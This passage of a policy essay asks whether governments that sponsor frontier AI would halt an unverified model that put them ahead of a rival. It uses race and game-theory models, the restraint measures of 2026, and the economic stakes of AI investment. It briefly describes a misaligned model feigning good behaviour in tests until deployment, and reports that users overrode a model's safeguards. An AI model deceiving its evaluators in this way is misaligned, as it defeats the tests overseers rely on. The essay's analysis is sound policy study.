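# Governments as Promoters of Frontier AI, and Whether They Would Stop It

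## What promoting and restraining frontier AI mean, and the claim at issue

Governments promote the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems by paying for them, finding land and electricity for them, buying them and advertising them. People also expect governments to stop a system that is too dangerous to use, and the two roles can conflict. By late 2026, some of the companies that build these systems were themselves asking for restraint. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) described executives and researchers who saw a race that they could not safely slow on their own, and who were urging governments, rivals and outside institutions to intervene. A government that has committed money, security plans or reputation to a technology is a *sponsoring state*. People disagree about whether a sponsoring state would stop an AI system that put it ahead of a rival,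 and the answer depends a good deal on what counts as stopping.

### Frontier models, and why nobody can certify them

A *frontier model* is an AI model at or near the highest level of general capability that anyone has reached. The boundary moves as more capable models appear, and governments have trouble defining it. President Donald Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 concerns "covered frontier models" but leaves the administration to define the phrase, according to R&D World's *Why Washington wants a 30-day look at frontier AI before it ships* (2026). Whether a model is covered depends on its skill at cyber operations, which officials measure with a classified benchmark. *Compute* means the chips, data centres and electricity that developers use to train and run AI models.

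*Training* produces the model. Software adjusts the weights, which are billions of internal numbers, until the model performs well on the examples and tasks its developers have chosen. *Release* then lets people outside the company use the model, and developers can limit who gets access. In spring 2026 Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, gave only about fifty partners, including Microsoft, Apple and Google, access to a system called Claude Mythos. R&D World reported that they used it to find more than 10,000 serious, previously unknown software flaws. The ability to find such flaws is as useful to attackers as to defenders. A developer can also publish the weights, as the Chinese company DeepSeek does, and then nobody can recall the copies. Even if a developer never releases a trained model, it can run the model internally, and a thief can copy it.

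Engineers can certify a bridge because they understand how it carries a load, but they have no comparable understanding of a frontier model, and tests only partly fill the gap. Joseph Carlsmith explains why in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), a report written at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. Testers can try only some of the inputs that a model will meet in use, and the world it is used in keeps changing. Nobody understands a model's inner workings well enough to predict from them how it will behave in untested cases. A model may also gain knowledge or abilities after release that it lacked during testing. And a model that had its own aims and understood its situation well enough would have reason to behave well until its developers deployed it.

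That argument rests on how such a system would be expected to reason, and Carlsmith made it before any of today's models existed. He does not dismiss testing. He does not expect even careless companies to knowingly deploy a system that plainly ignores instructions, because it would be of little use. But a model that passes its tests might still be a *misaligned model*, one that pursues aims its developers and users did not intend, and the test results would look the same if it were not. An *unverified model* is one whose safety nobody can yet demonstrate, whether or not it is dangerous. An official must either wait for proof, possibly for years, or accept a risk whose size nobody can state.

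### How a state promotes AI

*Promotion* is state action that speeds the building or use of frontier AI through funding, permits, purchases, investment, diplomacy or the removal of rules. States do it in five roles, and one government can hold them all at once. As a funder, the British government paid for Isambard-AI, a supercomputer in Bristol that researchers use for AI. As a host, the US Department of Energy chose four of its sites in July 2025 for private AI data centres. As a customer, the US government has proposed contract terms that would give it free rein over the AI tools it buys, according to a law-firm commentary, Mondaq's *License To Model* (2026). As a shareholder, the US government took a stake of about a tenth in the chipmaker Intel in August 2025. As an advocate, it set up a "Super Intelligence Force", using Trump's preferred name for AI, in October 2026 to keep the United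 States in the lead, according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force* (2026).

A government's role affects what it would lose by changing its mind. An advocate would be embarrassed, a shareholder would lose money, and a customer might lose a tool that its soldiers or analysts already rely on. Several of the roles also give a government power over the developer. A host can refuse a permit, and a customer can write conditions into a contract.

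### The ladder of restraint

*Restraint* is state action that slows, conditions or stops the building or use of frontier AI. It comes in steps of rising severity:

1. Conditions. The developer may go ahead if it accepts tests, audits or reporting. The order of 2 June 2026 asks developers to give the US government up to 30 days with a covered model before they pass it to other trusted partners.
2. Delay. The model comes out, but later. In late June 2026 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, postponed the full launch of GPT-5.6 at the US government's request, as TechCentral's *US government puts GPT-5.6 behind closed doors* reported.
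3. Limits on access. Some people may use the model and others may not. During the postponement OpenAI served only a small group of vetted partners, whose details it gave to the authorities.
4. A stop to release. Nobody outside the developer may use the model for as long as the order lasts.
5. A stop to training. The developer may not finish making the model, or may not begin. Anthropic urged federal pauses in training in November 2026, according to CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026).

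A *halt* is the strongest restraint, an order that stops a model's training, its release, or its use by people who already have it. Anthropic announced its six-week delay when it called for the federal pauses, but the company imposed it on itself, so the delay is neither a halt in this sense nor evidence about governments.

A measure's position on the ladder is a poor guide to its legal force. The 30-day review is voluntary. The White House finished the review's detailed framework in August 2026 but had not published it when CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) appeared the next month. Adam Conner (2026) nonetheless described the result as a de facto licensing system in *The Many Open Questions*, an article for the legal publication Lawfare. A request can be binding in practice when the company expects an order to follow. OpenAI's chief executive,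 Sam Altman, complained in June of "the government picking the customers".

Each step also has a drawback. Conditions are only as good as the tests behind them, and the problem with an unverified model is that those tests may be unreliable. Stopping release still leaves a trained model in a data centre. Stopping training prevents that, but it also forgoes whatever good the model would have done. In his 2026 essay *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Carlsmith doubts that restraint should be pictured as a single long pause. He prefers an arrangement in which restraint applies again at every new level of capability and developers have a real way to meet the standard and move on. Carlsmith now works at Anthropic but wrote the essay in a personal capacity.

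### Denying a rival and preventing an accident

A government may restrain AI to deny it to a rival, keeping models or chips from foreigners while its own firms and agencies carry on. Or it may restrain AI to prevent an accident, which means keeping a model from doing harm in anyone's hands, including the government's own. The same order can fit either purpose. In June 2026, the US Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Excluding foreigners fits denial, but the reason for the order, according to Mondaq, was reports that users could override the model's safeguards. That fits prevention, because faulty safeguards are also dangerous at home. A defender of the order could reply that hostile foreigners were the most likely to exploit the faults, and it is unclear from the order's wording alone which purpose came first.

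In an ambiguous case, it helps to ask who could still use the model the day after the order, and whether the government would have given the same order if it had no rival. Officials may also use an export law simply because it is the quickest power they have, so an order prompted by a real fear of accidents may be worded in terms of national security.

Restricting a model to keep it from rivals is different from restricting it for safety, and the two have to be kept apart when judging whether governments would stop dangerous systems they sponsor. A government that bars foreigners from its best model loses some sales and goodwill but protects its lead. It could issue many such orders and still be completely unwilling to stop for safety's sake. Restraint tests that willingness only when the government gives up some of its own advantage.

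### The claim in premises

A *race* is a contest in which each side speeds up because it expects to lose something important if the other is first. The claim at issue concerns a sponsoring state in a race, and it runs as follows:

1. States have strong motives to promote frontier AI.
2. Those motives turn into commitments, such as money spent, contracts signed, sites built and promises made in public.
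3. The commitments weaken the state's will or its ability to halt.
4. So a sponsoring state would let an unverified model go ahead if it beat a rival's.

The motives are the easiest part to document. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, who leads the Super Intelligence Force, told reporters that "the risk of not being first is high". *President Trump Names Jay Clayton As AI Czar* (2026), from the conservative outlet Townhall, quotes the remark from the Wall Street Journal. A politician's statement shows what he wants the public to hear, and it may overstate what his government would give up to be first. It would be evidence against strong motives if a government understood the advantage on offer and declined it, or treated AI in its budgets and defence plans as one industry among many.

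A government can have reasons to promote frontier AI without being committed to it. Governments announce investments that never arrive, and private companies may bear so much of the cost that a state would lose little by withdrawing. A state would also lose less if its contracts had easy exit clauses or if other industries could use the data centres. A government's commitment depends on what it would lose by changing course, and the size of an announcement is a poor guide to that.

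The claim that promoting AI weakens a government's willingness to stop it needs different evidence from the claim that it weakens the government's ability to do so. Officials are less willing to order a halt when they would look foolish or lose money by it. *The Closing Window* (2026), a workshop paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favours stopping the development of superhuman AI, lists ways in which governments could lose the ability to restrain AI even if they still wanted to: the spread of hardware, steady improvement in algorithms, and the release of catastrophically dangerous models. Promotion probably hastens some of these, for instance when a state helps build large data centres in many countries.

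Yet commitments can also make it easier for a government to restrain frontier AI. Carlsmith points out that frontier AI depends on large amounts of compute from a very specific supply chain, which gives anyone who wants to restrain it considerable leverage, and a state can reach data centres more easily if it hosts them. The premise would therefore fail if heavily committed states halted dangerous technologies about as often as uncommitted ones, or if they regularly used their permits, shares and contracts to do so.

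Even if all of this holds, the conclusion does not strictly follow. A government that is less willing to stop may still do so when the danger looks grave, and whether a halt is worthwhile depends on the odds of disaster and on what the rival would do. The best evidence against the conclusion would be a government that believes its model is ahead but stops it to prevent an accident while the rival carries on. The best evidence for it would be a release that a government allowed over its own evaluators' objections because a rival was close behind. Ordinary releases that end well are weak evidence, since the model may have been safe and officials may have had good reason to think so. Governments also leave fewer traces of projects they quietly drop than of those they complete, so a count of known cases will tend to make restraint look rarer than it was.

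Carlsmith argues for the part of the claim that concerns incentives. He lists profit, power for one's country, prestige and the wish to beat competitors as reasons to deploy a system that may be misaligned. He thinks good performance in tests will make these incentives harder to resist, because tests show usefulness far better than they show safety. But he also notes that competition among drug companies has not ruined drug safety, possibly because regulation and liability set minimum standards. In his 2026 essay he calls himself comparatively optimistic about domestic regulation of AI, though still fairly pessimistic in absolute terms.

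Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, agree that states are racing but don't think they have to. On the book's website, in *Wouldn’t some nations reject a ban?*, they argue that no government would rush ahead if it understood that superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, would kill everyone, including its makers. In *Isn’t it smarter to rush ahead*, they argue that the main obstacle is world leaders' lack of understanding. Yudkowsky sees little value in weaker measures and would count only a treaty that shuts AI down as success, according to The Decoder's *"If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies" researchers warn*.

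Katja Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, an essay for the research group AI Impacts, doubts the claim more directly. She lists valuable technologies that societies have slowed out of caution or on ethical grounds, from nuclear energy to the genetic manipulation of humans, and argues that every rational government should fear losing power to systems whose goals nobody can verify. Her list offers less evidence about technologies that promise a government victory over a rival, where the claim is strongest. Few of her examples did so, and she concedes that the weapons she includes perhaps just are not useful.

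## The security motive: why states fear falling behind a rival

Few of the technologies on Grace's list promised a government victory over a rival. Frontier AI might, and a government that thinks so has a reason to promote it even if it would rather nobody had it. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) gives the classic account of this problem. The *security dilemma* is that many of the steps a state takes to make itself safer make other states less safe. A householder can put bars on the windows without threatening anyone, but the navy Britain needed before the First World War to keep its shipping lanes open could also raid coasts and cut off colonies. The Germans regarded their own colonies as hostages to it. When Germany built a fleet, the British saw it as a weapon aimed at them, and there was no world government to hold either side to a promise.

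A state that holds back may be harmed if its rival does not, and Jervis thought that fear of this did most to drive the security dilemma. A state can wait to see what its rival does if the harm would be small, but it has to act on the first ambiguous sign if the harm would be large. Americans had this argument about the hydrogen bomb. Opponents of a crash programme thought the United States would be safe even if the Soviet Union got ahead for a time, but advocates warned that in that case "catastrophe becomes all but certain". The Soviet Union was trying to build the bomb, and it tested a two-stage design in 1955, three years after the United States.

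According to Jervis, the security dilemma is worst when attack is easier than defence and nobody can tell preparations for one from the other. States that only want to be safe then behave like aggressors. Frontier AI clearly meets the second condition, since a model that finds software flaws is useful to both attackers and defenders, and a data centre looks the same whatever its owners intend. Whether AI favours attackers is less clear. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) reports fears that advanced AI could locate submarines and mobile missile launchers and so remove a country's nuclear deterrent. It also reports the political scientist James Fearon's view that countermeasures would defeat such an attempt. The paper adds that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, so two governments may disagree about which is ahead.

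### A race in which safety costs speed

The security dilemma explains why a state would build a dangerous technology. How carefully it would build is a separate matter, and Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, a report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, made a simple mathematical model of it. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI, and three quantities describe each team:

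- Capability, *c*, is the team's skill at building AI. Chance sets it anywhere between 0 and a maximum, *µ*, with every value equally likely.
- Safety, *s*, is the level of precaution the team chooses, from 1 (complete) to 0 (none).
- Enmity, *e*, is how much the team minds a rival's success. At 0 it does not care who wins. At 1 a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster.

Each team's score is its capability minus its chosen safety level *s*, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. Suppose team A has capability 0.9 and chooses safety 0.8, while team B has capability 0.7 and chooses safety 0.5. A scores 0.1 and B scores 0.2, so the less capable team wins, and its AI has a 50% chance of causing a disaster.

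To find out how much safety the teams would choose, Armstrong and colleagues look for a *Nash equilibrium*, a set of choices from which no team gains by changing its own choice alone. Take two teams with enmity 1 and *µ* = 1, neither of which knows its own capability or the other's. At the equilibrium, both choose safety of one half. If one team cut its safety by one percentage point from there, its chance of winning would rise by one point. That extra point is worth only half a point of utility, because the team's AI works only half the time. The cut would also add one point of disaster risk in the half of cases that the team would have won anyway, which cancels the gain. Neither team therefore has a reason to change its choice, and the risk of disaster is 50%.

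The same formulas give the risk of disaster in other cases:

| Case | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows every team's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, *e* = 1, *µ* = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, *e* = 1, *µ* = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Two teams, *e* = 0.5, *µ* = 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Two teams, *e* = 1, *µ* = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

Risk usually rises with the number of teams and with the enmity between them. It falls as *µ* rises, because skill then counts for more and cutting corners for less. Adding teams can reduce the risk, however, when skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability, because a weak and reckless team is then less likely to win.

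Better intelligence about a rival can make a state either more careful or less. In the model, a team that knows it is weak has little to lose by gambling. When every team knows the others' capabilities, the leading team's safety equals its lead divided by its enmity, so a leader that is barely ahead takes hardly any precautions. Two randomly drawn teams are on average only a third of a point apart, which is where the 67% comes from. But a leader that knows it is far enough ahead takes full precautions.

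The model leaves out much that matters to governments. No one in it can inspect a rival or order a halt, and each team chooses its safety level only once. The model also caps enmity at 1, the level at which a team considers a rival's safe success as bad as a disaster for everyone. This excludes teams that would prefer a disaster to a rival's success. Most of the alarming figures assume an enmity of 1.

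### When each side would rather hold back

Two games from game theory help show whether a race like this is avoidable. In a *prisoner's dilemma*, each side is better off racing whatever the other does, even though both would prefer mutual restraint to a race. In an *assurance game*, mutual restraint is each side's first choice, and a side races only because it expects the other to. Jervis illustrates the assurance game with Rousseau's story of hunters who can trap a stag if they all stay at their posts. Each prefers stag to rabbit, but a hunter who suspects that a companion will run after a rabbit is better off chasing one too.

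Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that a race to superintelligence is an assurance game, which they call a trust dilemma. In their illustration, two states each get 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and its rival gets 0. If the rival holds back with probability *p*, holding back is worth 10*p* on average and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), so a state should hold back whenever *p* is above one in nine.

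If racing alone were worth 12 instead of 2, the game would be a prisoner's dilemma, and each state would do better to race however much it trusted the other. If racing alone were still worth 2 but being left behind were worth minus 100, it would still be an assurance game, but a state would need to be about 93% sure that its rival would hold back before it did the same. A government that thinks it can control a superintelligence and use it to win permanently will probably see a prisoner's dilemma. One that thinks the winner would probably be ruined too will see an assurance game, but may still race if it distrusts its rival enough.

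Katzke and Futerman give an example of how a state could knowingly take an enormous risk. Suppose the United States believes there is a 10% chance that it would lose control of its own superintelligence, and a 20% chance that China will build one if America does not. Suppose it also regards being at China's mercy as no better than extinction. A government that cares above all about its survival would then go ahead, but would hold back if persuaded that the Chinese risk was below 10%. However, nobody can estimate the risk of losing control of an unverified model with any confidence, and officials who want to go ahead have a strong incentive to choose a low figure.

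Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) drop the assumption that being at a rival's mercy is as bad as extinction in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, a preprint that has not been peer reviewed. In their model, two states each choose between pausing and racing, and racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe, based on surveys of AI researchers. When the states are nearly level and catastrophe does not seem bad enough to deter them, a race is the only stable outcome. When catastrophe seems extremely bad, both pause. Between these extremes, some cases are assurance games, in which each state does best to pause if the other pauses and to race if the other races. In other cases, the leader pauses while the laggard races to catch up.

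In that last outcome the leading state does stop, contrary to the claim that a sponsoring state would not stop an AI model that put it ahead. This happens when the leader has a large lead and a strong fear of catastrophe. Roussel and colleagues think the conditions for a pause are limited now but improving as people worry more about losing control. Much of their evidence for this is open letters and polls, including one in which 64% of Americans said that superintelligence should wait until it is demonstrably safe and controllable. But their model is about the beliefs of presidents and generals, and how much they worry is harder to measure.

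### Racing as American doctrine

In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays arguing that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage. He wanted the United States to compete hard, partly for the sake of safety. A healthy lead, he argued, would let the country give up some of it to do extra safety work at the critical moment, and negotiate an international safety regime from a position of strength.

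This is close to what the leading team does in the model of Armstrong and colleagues when it knows that it is well ahead. But that team uses its lead to be safer because doing so is its best move in the model, and Rendall and colleagues object that a real government might use the lead for something else. They note that the Trump administration has said it wants "global AI dominance" while showing little concern about whether a superintelligence would pursue the aims its makers intended. They also doubt that China would do nothing while America moved further ahead, and they point out that an American monopoly could help a dictator in the United States.

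In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, took up the idea and recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project, the wartime effort to build the atomic bomb. Its goal would be artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that does most mental work at least as well as the most competent people. Katzke and Futerman, writing a month later, thought the recommendation had so far had little effect. Most American politicians wanted a general technological lead over China, a less specific aim than being first to superintelligence.

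The Trump administration put more emphasis on the race. In July 2025 it published *Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan*, which was based on the premise that the United States was in a race for global dominance in AI. The plan proposed to win by removing regulations that hindered companies, helping them build data centres, and exporting American technology to allies. It left the building of models to private companies rather than proposing a Manhattan Project. It also recommended that the government evaluate frontier models for national security risks and support research into understanding and controlling them, so it did not treat all scrutiny as an obstacle to winning.

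*From Industry Deregulation to Security Integration* (2026), from Fudan University in Shanghai, treats the plan as the point at which the administration moved from removing rules to steering the industry. By June 2026 Trump had signed a memorandum telling military and intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster. The Fudan analysis predicts a security dilemma, in which one country speeds up its military use of AI and others feel pressure to catch up.

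Officials who think in terms of a race can forget that not racing is an option. Jervis quotes a British army memorandum of 1903 about a railway near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. Its author compared what would happen if Britain alone built one, if Russia alone did, and if both did, and concluded that Britain should build. He did not mention the possibility that neither would. Trump's slogan of September 2026, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", similarly omits the possibility that everybody loses.

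### Is China racing?

Rendall and colleagues find little public sign that China is trying to beat America to superintelligence, and they see neither the secrecy nor the technology controls that marked the nuclear arms race. They quote Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who has researched the rhetoric of the AI race and calls the story of a Chinese dash for superintelligence "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". They say much of the lobbying comes from technology companies, which have an interest in the story being believed. That interest is a reason to check the companies' claims, though the claims could still be right.

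The main alternative is that China's leaders care most about *diffusion*, the spread of AI through factories, offices and public services, which is the stated aim of their 2025 "AI Plus" plan. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist, and Allan Dafoe have studied electricity as a precedent for AI. Katzke and Futerman conclude from this work that a country can stay competitive without being at the frontier when a general-purpose technology spreads gradually. If China's leaders see AI this way and are right, the United States would give up much less by stopping one dangerous model than talk of a race implies.

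However, in autumn 2025 Eddie Wu, the chief executive of the Chinese technology company Alibaba, announced a roadmap to superintelligence with more than $53 billion of investment, as Roussel and colleagues mention. This was a company's ambition, and a government that wants AI to spread through the economy may still welcome it. But the data centres and engineers needed for that can also train frontier models, so China could change course without starting from nothing. Its government may also be doing something different from what it says in public. The most likely reading is that Chinese companies are competing at the frontier but their government has not visibly committed to reaching superintelligence first. Rendall and colleagues warn that it may make that commitment if it comes to believe that America already has.

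American behaviour has also been inconsistent. The government has repeatedly loosened its limits on selling advanced chips to China, and has let Nvidia ship its H200 chips there under certain conditions. It would be unlikely to allow these sales if it were sure it was in a race for survival with China.

The United States has misjudged a rival's pace before. After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, in October 1957, American intelligence analysts predicted that the Soviets could have hundreds of long-range missiles within a few years. Politicians and journalists talked of a "missile gap", and John F. Kennedy campaigned on it in 1960. Then American satellites photographed the Soviet launch sites, and in September 1961 the intelligence agencies cut their estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers, which meant the United States was ahead. Kennedy's administration kept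 building missiles anyway, and by 1967 the United States had 1,000 of its new Minuteman missiles.

The episode shows that a state can race hard against a rival that is well behind, and that learning of its lead may not slow it down much. The comparison with AI is limited because satellites can count missile launchers but cannot show how capable a model is. States can also make the opposite mistake and underestimate a threat. Jervis blames British policy towards Hitler partly on too much sympathy for what looked like an insecure Germany with limited grievances.

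### The Manhattan Trap

Katzke and Futerman assume for the sake of argument, as advocates of racing do, that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage and that governments are rational and know this. They argue that anyone who believes these things should not want to race, because a state would have to get past three dangers in turn.

The first is war. If America's rivals know that its project would put them at America's mercy, they have reason to attack the data centres before it is finished, or to steal the results. Good security makes theft harder, which makes an attack more tempting. A rival might hold off if it thought it could win the race itself, but then the race would be so close that America would have no lead it could use for safety work. Some strategists now propose deterrence by sabotage as a policy, and it relies on the same threat of attack.

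Another danger is loss of control. To gain a decisive advantage, a state would probably have to improve its AI very rapidly, so that it pulled away from every other state and AI system. Methods of control that work on one model may then fail on the next, with little time to devise others. The last danger is that an American victory might end the democracy that the race was meant to protect, because whoever controlled a system that could overpower foreign armies could also overpower their own country's institutions.

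A defender of racing can accept all three points and still reply that being left behind is worse. Katzke and Futerman say that a state needs only modest confidence in its rival, because mutual restraint is so much better than a race. But as the example with minus 100 shows, the confidence needed also depends on how much worse it is to be left behind than to race, and on their own premises the state left behind is at its rival's mercy. They could answer that a race is nearly as bad, since it may bring war or extinction. If so, a little trust is enough. The disagreement therefore depends on how dangerous a race would be for a state that takes part. The argument will not persuade someone who distrusts China and puts that danger at 10%, and it is hardly needed for someone who puts it at 80%.

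Better information about the rival would help in either case. Jervis thought that inspection could ease the dilemma when each side would cooperate if it expected the other to. He also thought that breaking a large bargain into small steps helped, because a side that cheated on one step would gain little and the other would soon find out. Katzke and Futerman are optimistic about inspection because a superintelligence project would need huge data centres that satellites could see. They concede that this would change if developers could spread training across many sites or needed much less compute.

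A more damaging reply, I think, is that Katzke and Futerman object to a race to superintelligence but not to a general technological lead. They think arms control for AI as a whole is unlikely to work because military and civilian uses are so hard to tell apart. A government could accept all of *The Manhattan Trap* and still release an unverified model that gave it a modest edge in cyber operations, reasoning that this model was not a superintelligence. Its rival could reason the same way about the next one. The paper gives them no way to tell which model to stop, and any test for that would have to work on systems that nobody yet knows how to verify.

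## The economic motive: growth, investment and financial markets

A government that saw no rival in AI would still have a reason to keep its AI companies building, because their spending adds to growth and supports share prices. Charles Lindblom, a political economist at Yale, explained in *Politics and Markets* (1977) how investment can constrain officials even if no company asks them for anything. He called the result the *privileged position of business*. The reasoning runs as follows:

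1. In a market economy, private companies decide how much to invest, where to build and whom to employ.
2. A government can forbid a company to do something, but it cannot order the company to invest. It has to make investment attractive.
3. Voters blame the government when jobs and growth disappear, whoever made the decisions.
4. A measure that lowers profits makes companies invest less. They need not be trying to punish anyone.
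5. Officials foresee this, and those who want to stay in office avoid such measures.

Lindblom argues that business influences government even without donations or friendships, and even where different people run the two. A review of his book in The New York Review of Books contrasts it with the work of analysts such as C. Wright Mills, who described how the same people held power in both. Blokland's *Politics is no Match for Business* applies Lindblom's idea to Tesla's car factory in the German state of Brandenburg, which had a social democratic government. Local residents voted against expanding the factory in a non-binding poll in February 2024, and three months later their council approved a smaller expansion.

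Lindblom's critics thought he made the constraint sound too uniform. The political scientist David Vogel pointed out in *Fluctuating Fortunes* (1989) that American companies lost many fights between the mid-1960s and the mid-1970s, when Congress passed strict laws on pollution and workplace safety. Voters took prosperity for granted in those years, and business regained its influence once they began to worry about the economy. Adam Przeworski and Michael Wallerstein showed in 1988 that the design of a measure also matters. In their model, a government can tax the profits owners spend on themselves without reducing investment. The sociologist Fred Block, who made an argument much like Lindblom's in 1977, thought officials had more freedom in wars and depressions.

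If Vogel is right, officials should find it easiest to restrain companies during a boom, but AI investment is part of the present boom. Block's point suggests officials would have more freedom to do so after a serious accident. Lindblom's claim is hard to test because there is no record of measures that officials never propose.

### How much American growth comes from AI

The American economy grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter of 2026, according to *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (Brown, 2026). The government's first estimate was 3.4%, which was already the fastest growth in a year. *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment* (Rainey, 2026) reported that spending on computers and related equipment had risen at an annual rate of 37.4%. Trump told reporters that "the country is doing unbelievably well".

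How much of this growth comes from AI depends on how one treats imports. Gross domestic product (GDP) is the value of what a country produces, so statisticians subtract imports when calculating it. If a company spends $100 on a data centre, including $75 on foreign equipment, investment rises by $100 but GDP rises by only $25.

Economists at the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, estimated that AI investment, after subtracting imports, contributed 0.73 percentage points of the 2.1% growth in the first quarter of 2026, or about a third. Axios' *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP* (2026) reported that this estimate subtracts 0.45 points for net imports of computers and parts, so the share before imports was more than half. For the year to the second quarter, *How much is AI contributing to US economic growth?*, by James Knightley, an economist at the bank ING, put the share at 44% to 50% before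 imports, depending on what counts as AI investment, and at 36% after subtracting them.

These estimates are probably somewhat high, because the national accounts have no line for AI. *The AI Buildout and the Economy* (Soto, Thieu and Allen, 2026), the note behind the Federal Reserve figures, therefore counts all software, computers and power facilities, including those unrelated to AI.

AI's share of growth also does not measure what the country would lose without AI, since some other spending would have taken its place. Jason Furman, a Harvard economist who advised President Obama, tried to estimate the loss in *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (2026). He used the Federal Reserve's own model of the economy to compare the United States with one in which data-centre investment had stayed on its earlier trend. He estimated that by the third quarter of 2026 the extra investment had raised GDP by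 only about 0.3%, mainly because he assumed that companies imported 75% of it. With the stock-market boom included, the figure was about 0.6%. If the building stopped and the market gains vanished, growth in the model would be about half a percentage point lower in the next year and a quarter of a point lower in the year after. That would not be a recession, though Furman stresses that the estimate comes from a single model.

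### What six months without investment would cost

Suppose a government ordered a halt so sweeping that the four largest spenders stopped investing for half a year. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, puts their planned capital spending for 2026, which means spending on buildings and equipment, at these levels:

| Company | Planned for 2026 |
|---|---|
| Amazon | $220 billion |
| Google | $195–205 billion |
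| Microsoft | $170 billion |
| Meta | $135–145 billion |
| Total | $720–740 billion |

Losing half of the $730 billion midpoint would cut investment by $365 billion. Furman equates $840 billion with about 2.5% of GDP, which implies annual American output of about $33.6 trillion, so the lost investment would equal about 1.1% of a year's output. If three quarters of it would have been spent on imports, American production would fall by about $91 billion, or 0.27%, before any knock-on effects.

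Halting one model would cost far less. The four companies also buy warehouses, ordinary office computing and data centres abroad, and they would have no reason to stop building because one model was unavailable. The chips intended for it could run older models or a competitor's. A halt would also only postpone some of the spending.

A developer's sales give a better idea of how much a halt would cost. In November 2026 the stock market valued Anthropic at about 40 times its sales over the previous year, according to Reuters' *Anthropic shares tumble after record IPO as AI trade faces reality check*, which implies sales of roughly $40 billion. If all its models went offline for six months and no customer switched to a competitor, the loss would be about $20 billion, or 0.06% of a year's US economic output. Anthropic is growing quickly, but even twice that loss would be only about 0.12%.

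The calculation leaves out how investors would react. Share prices reflect expected profits over many years, so a small halt could have a large effect through the stock market if investors thought the government might halt later models too.

### The stock market as a constraint

According to Furman, seven companies account for about two fifths of the increase in the value of American public companies since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Their combined value has more than tripled, while the rest of the market has risen by about half. Rising share prices make people spend more. Knightley estimates the extra spending at about $144 billion a year, or 0.44% of GDP, but he counts the whole rise in households' financial assets since ChatGPT's release, some of which has other causes.

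The companies now need investors' goodwill more than before. Amazon, Google and Meta together had more than $36 billion left over after running costs and investment in the third quarter of 2025. A year later they were about $45 billion short, according to Financial Times figures in Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*. The market value of the four largest spenders fell by nearly $900 billion after they reported quarterly results.

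Anthropic went public on 19 November 2026, raising $93.5 billion, the most in any listing. Investors had hoped the sale would revive AI shares. Anthropic closed its first day of trading worth about $1.76 trillion, but its shares fell 8.5% the next day. The National's *Anthropic's post-IPO slide shows hype not enough to ease AI investor fears* (2026) reported that the wider sell-off had pushed the S&P 500, the main index of large American companies, more than 10% below its recent high. The technology-heavy Nasdaq lost all its gains for the year. By the end of the month Anthropic was worth about $1.3 trillion, according to Scripps News.

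This happened without a halt. Investors worried about high interest rates, a price war between Anthropic and OpenAI, and a scandal at Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, whose shares fell by more than 14% on reports of an investigation into its accounting. Ya Libnan's *Anthropic was supposed to save the AI trade. What went wrong?* (2026) recounts that documents released in Congress showed the Commerce Department had approved the sale of more than 879,000 AI chips to Chinese companies, and that investors also worried that stricter export controls might follow. Lindblom's officials would fear this reaction, and it came before Congress had passed anything.

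Investors do not always object to caution, however. Anthropic's shares rose by more than 10% on 30 November, the day its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced the company's six-week delay and called for federal pauses, according to The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*. Some of the rise was probably a recovery from a fall the week before, and a voluntary delay may alarm investors less than one ordered by a government.

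### When the treasury takes a share

In Lindblom's account, officials depend on companies indirectly, through voters. The United States has also given its treasury a direct interest in chipmakers. It paid $8.9 billion for a 9.9% stake in Intel, mostly with money it had already promised the company as grants. The government took no seat on the board and agreed to vote with the directors in most matters. It would lose money if demand for chips fell, but Intel makes few of the specialised chips that train frontier models, so halting one model would hardly affect Intel's value.

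The government's share of chip sales to China gives it a more direct conflict of interest. In August 2025 Nvidia and its competitor AMD agreed to pay the government 15% of their revenue from certain chips sold there, in return for export licences. In December Trump set the share for Nvidia's more powerful H200 chips at 25%. Under these terms the government earns money when it relaxes export controls meant to keep technology from a rival. Critics pointed out that the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports.

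If all 879,000 approved chips sold for $25,000 each and the treasury received a quarter of the proceeds, it would collect about $5.5 billion, or roughly a thousandth of annual federal revenue. Officials would be unwise to weaken security for so little. More likely, they had other reasons to allow the sales, such as keeping Chinese companies dependent on American chips, and the payment made the decision easier to defend.

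### Growth as a reason to loosen rules

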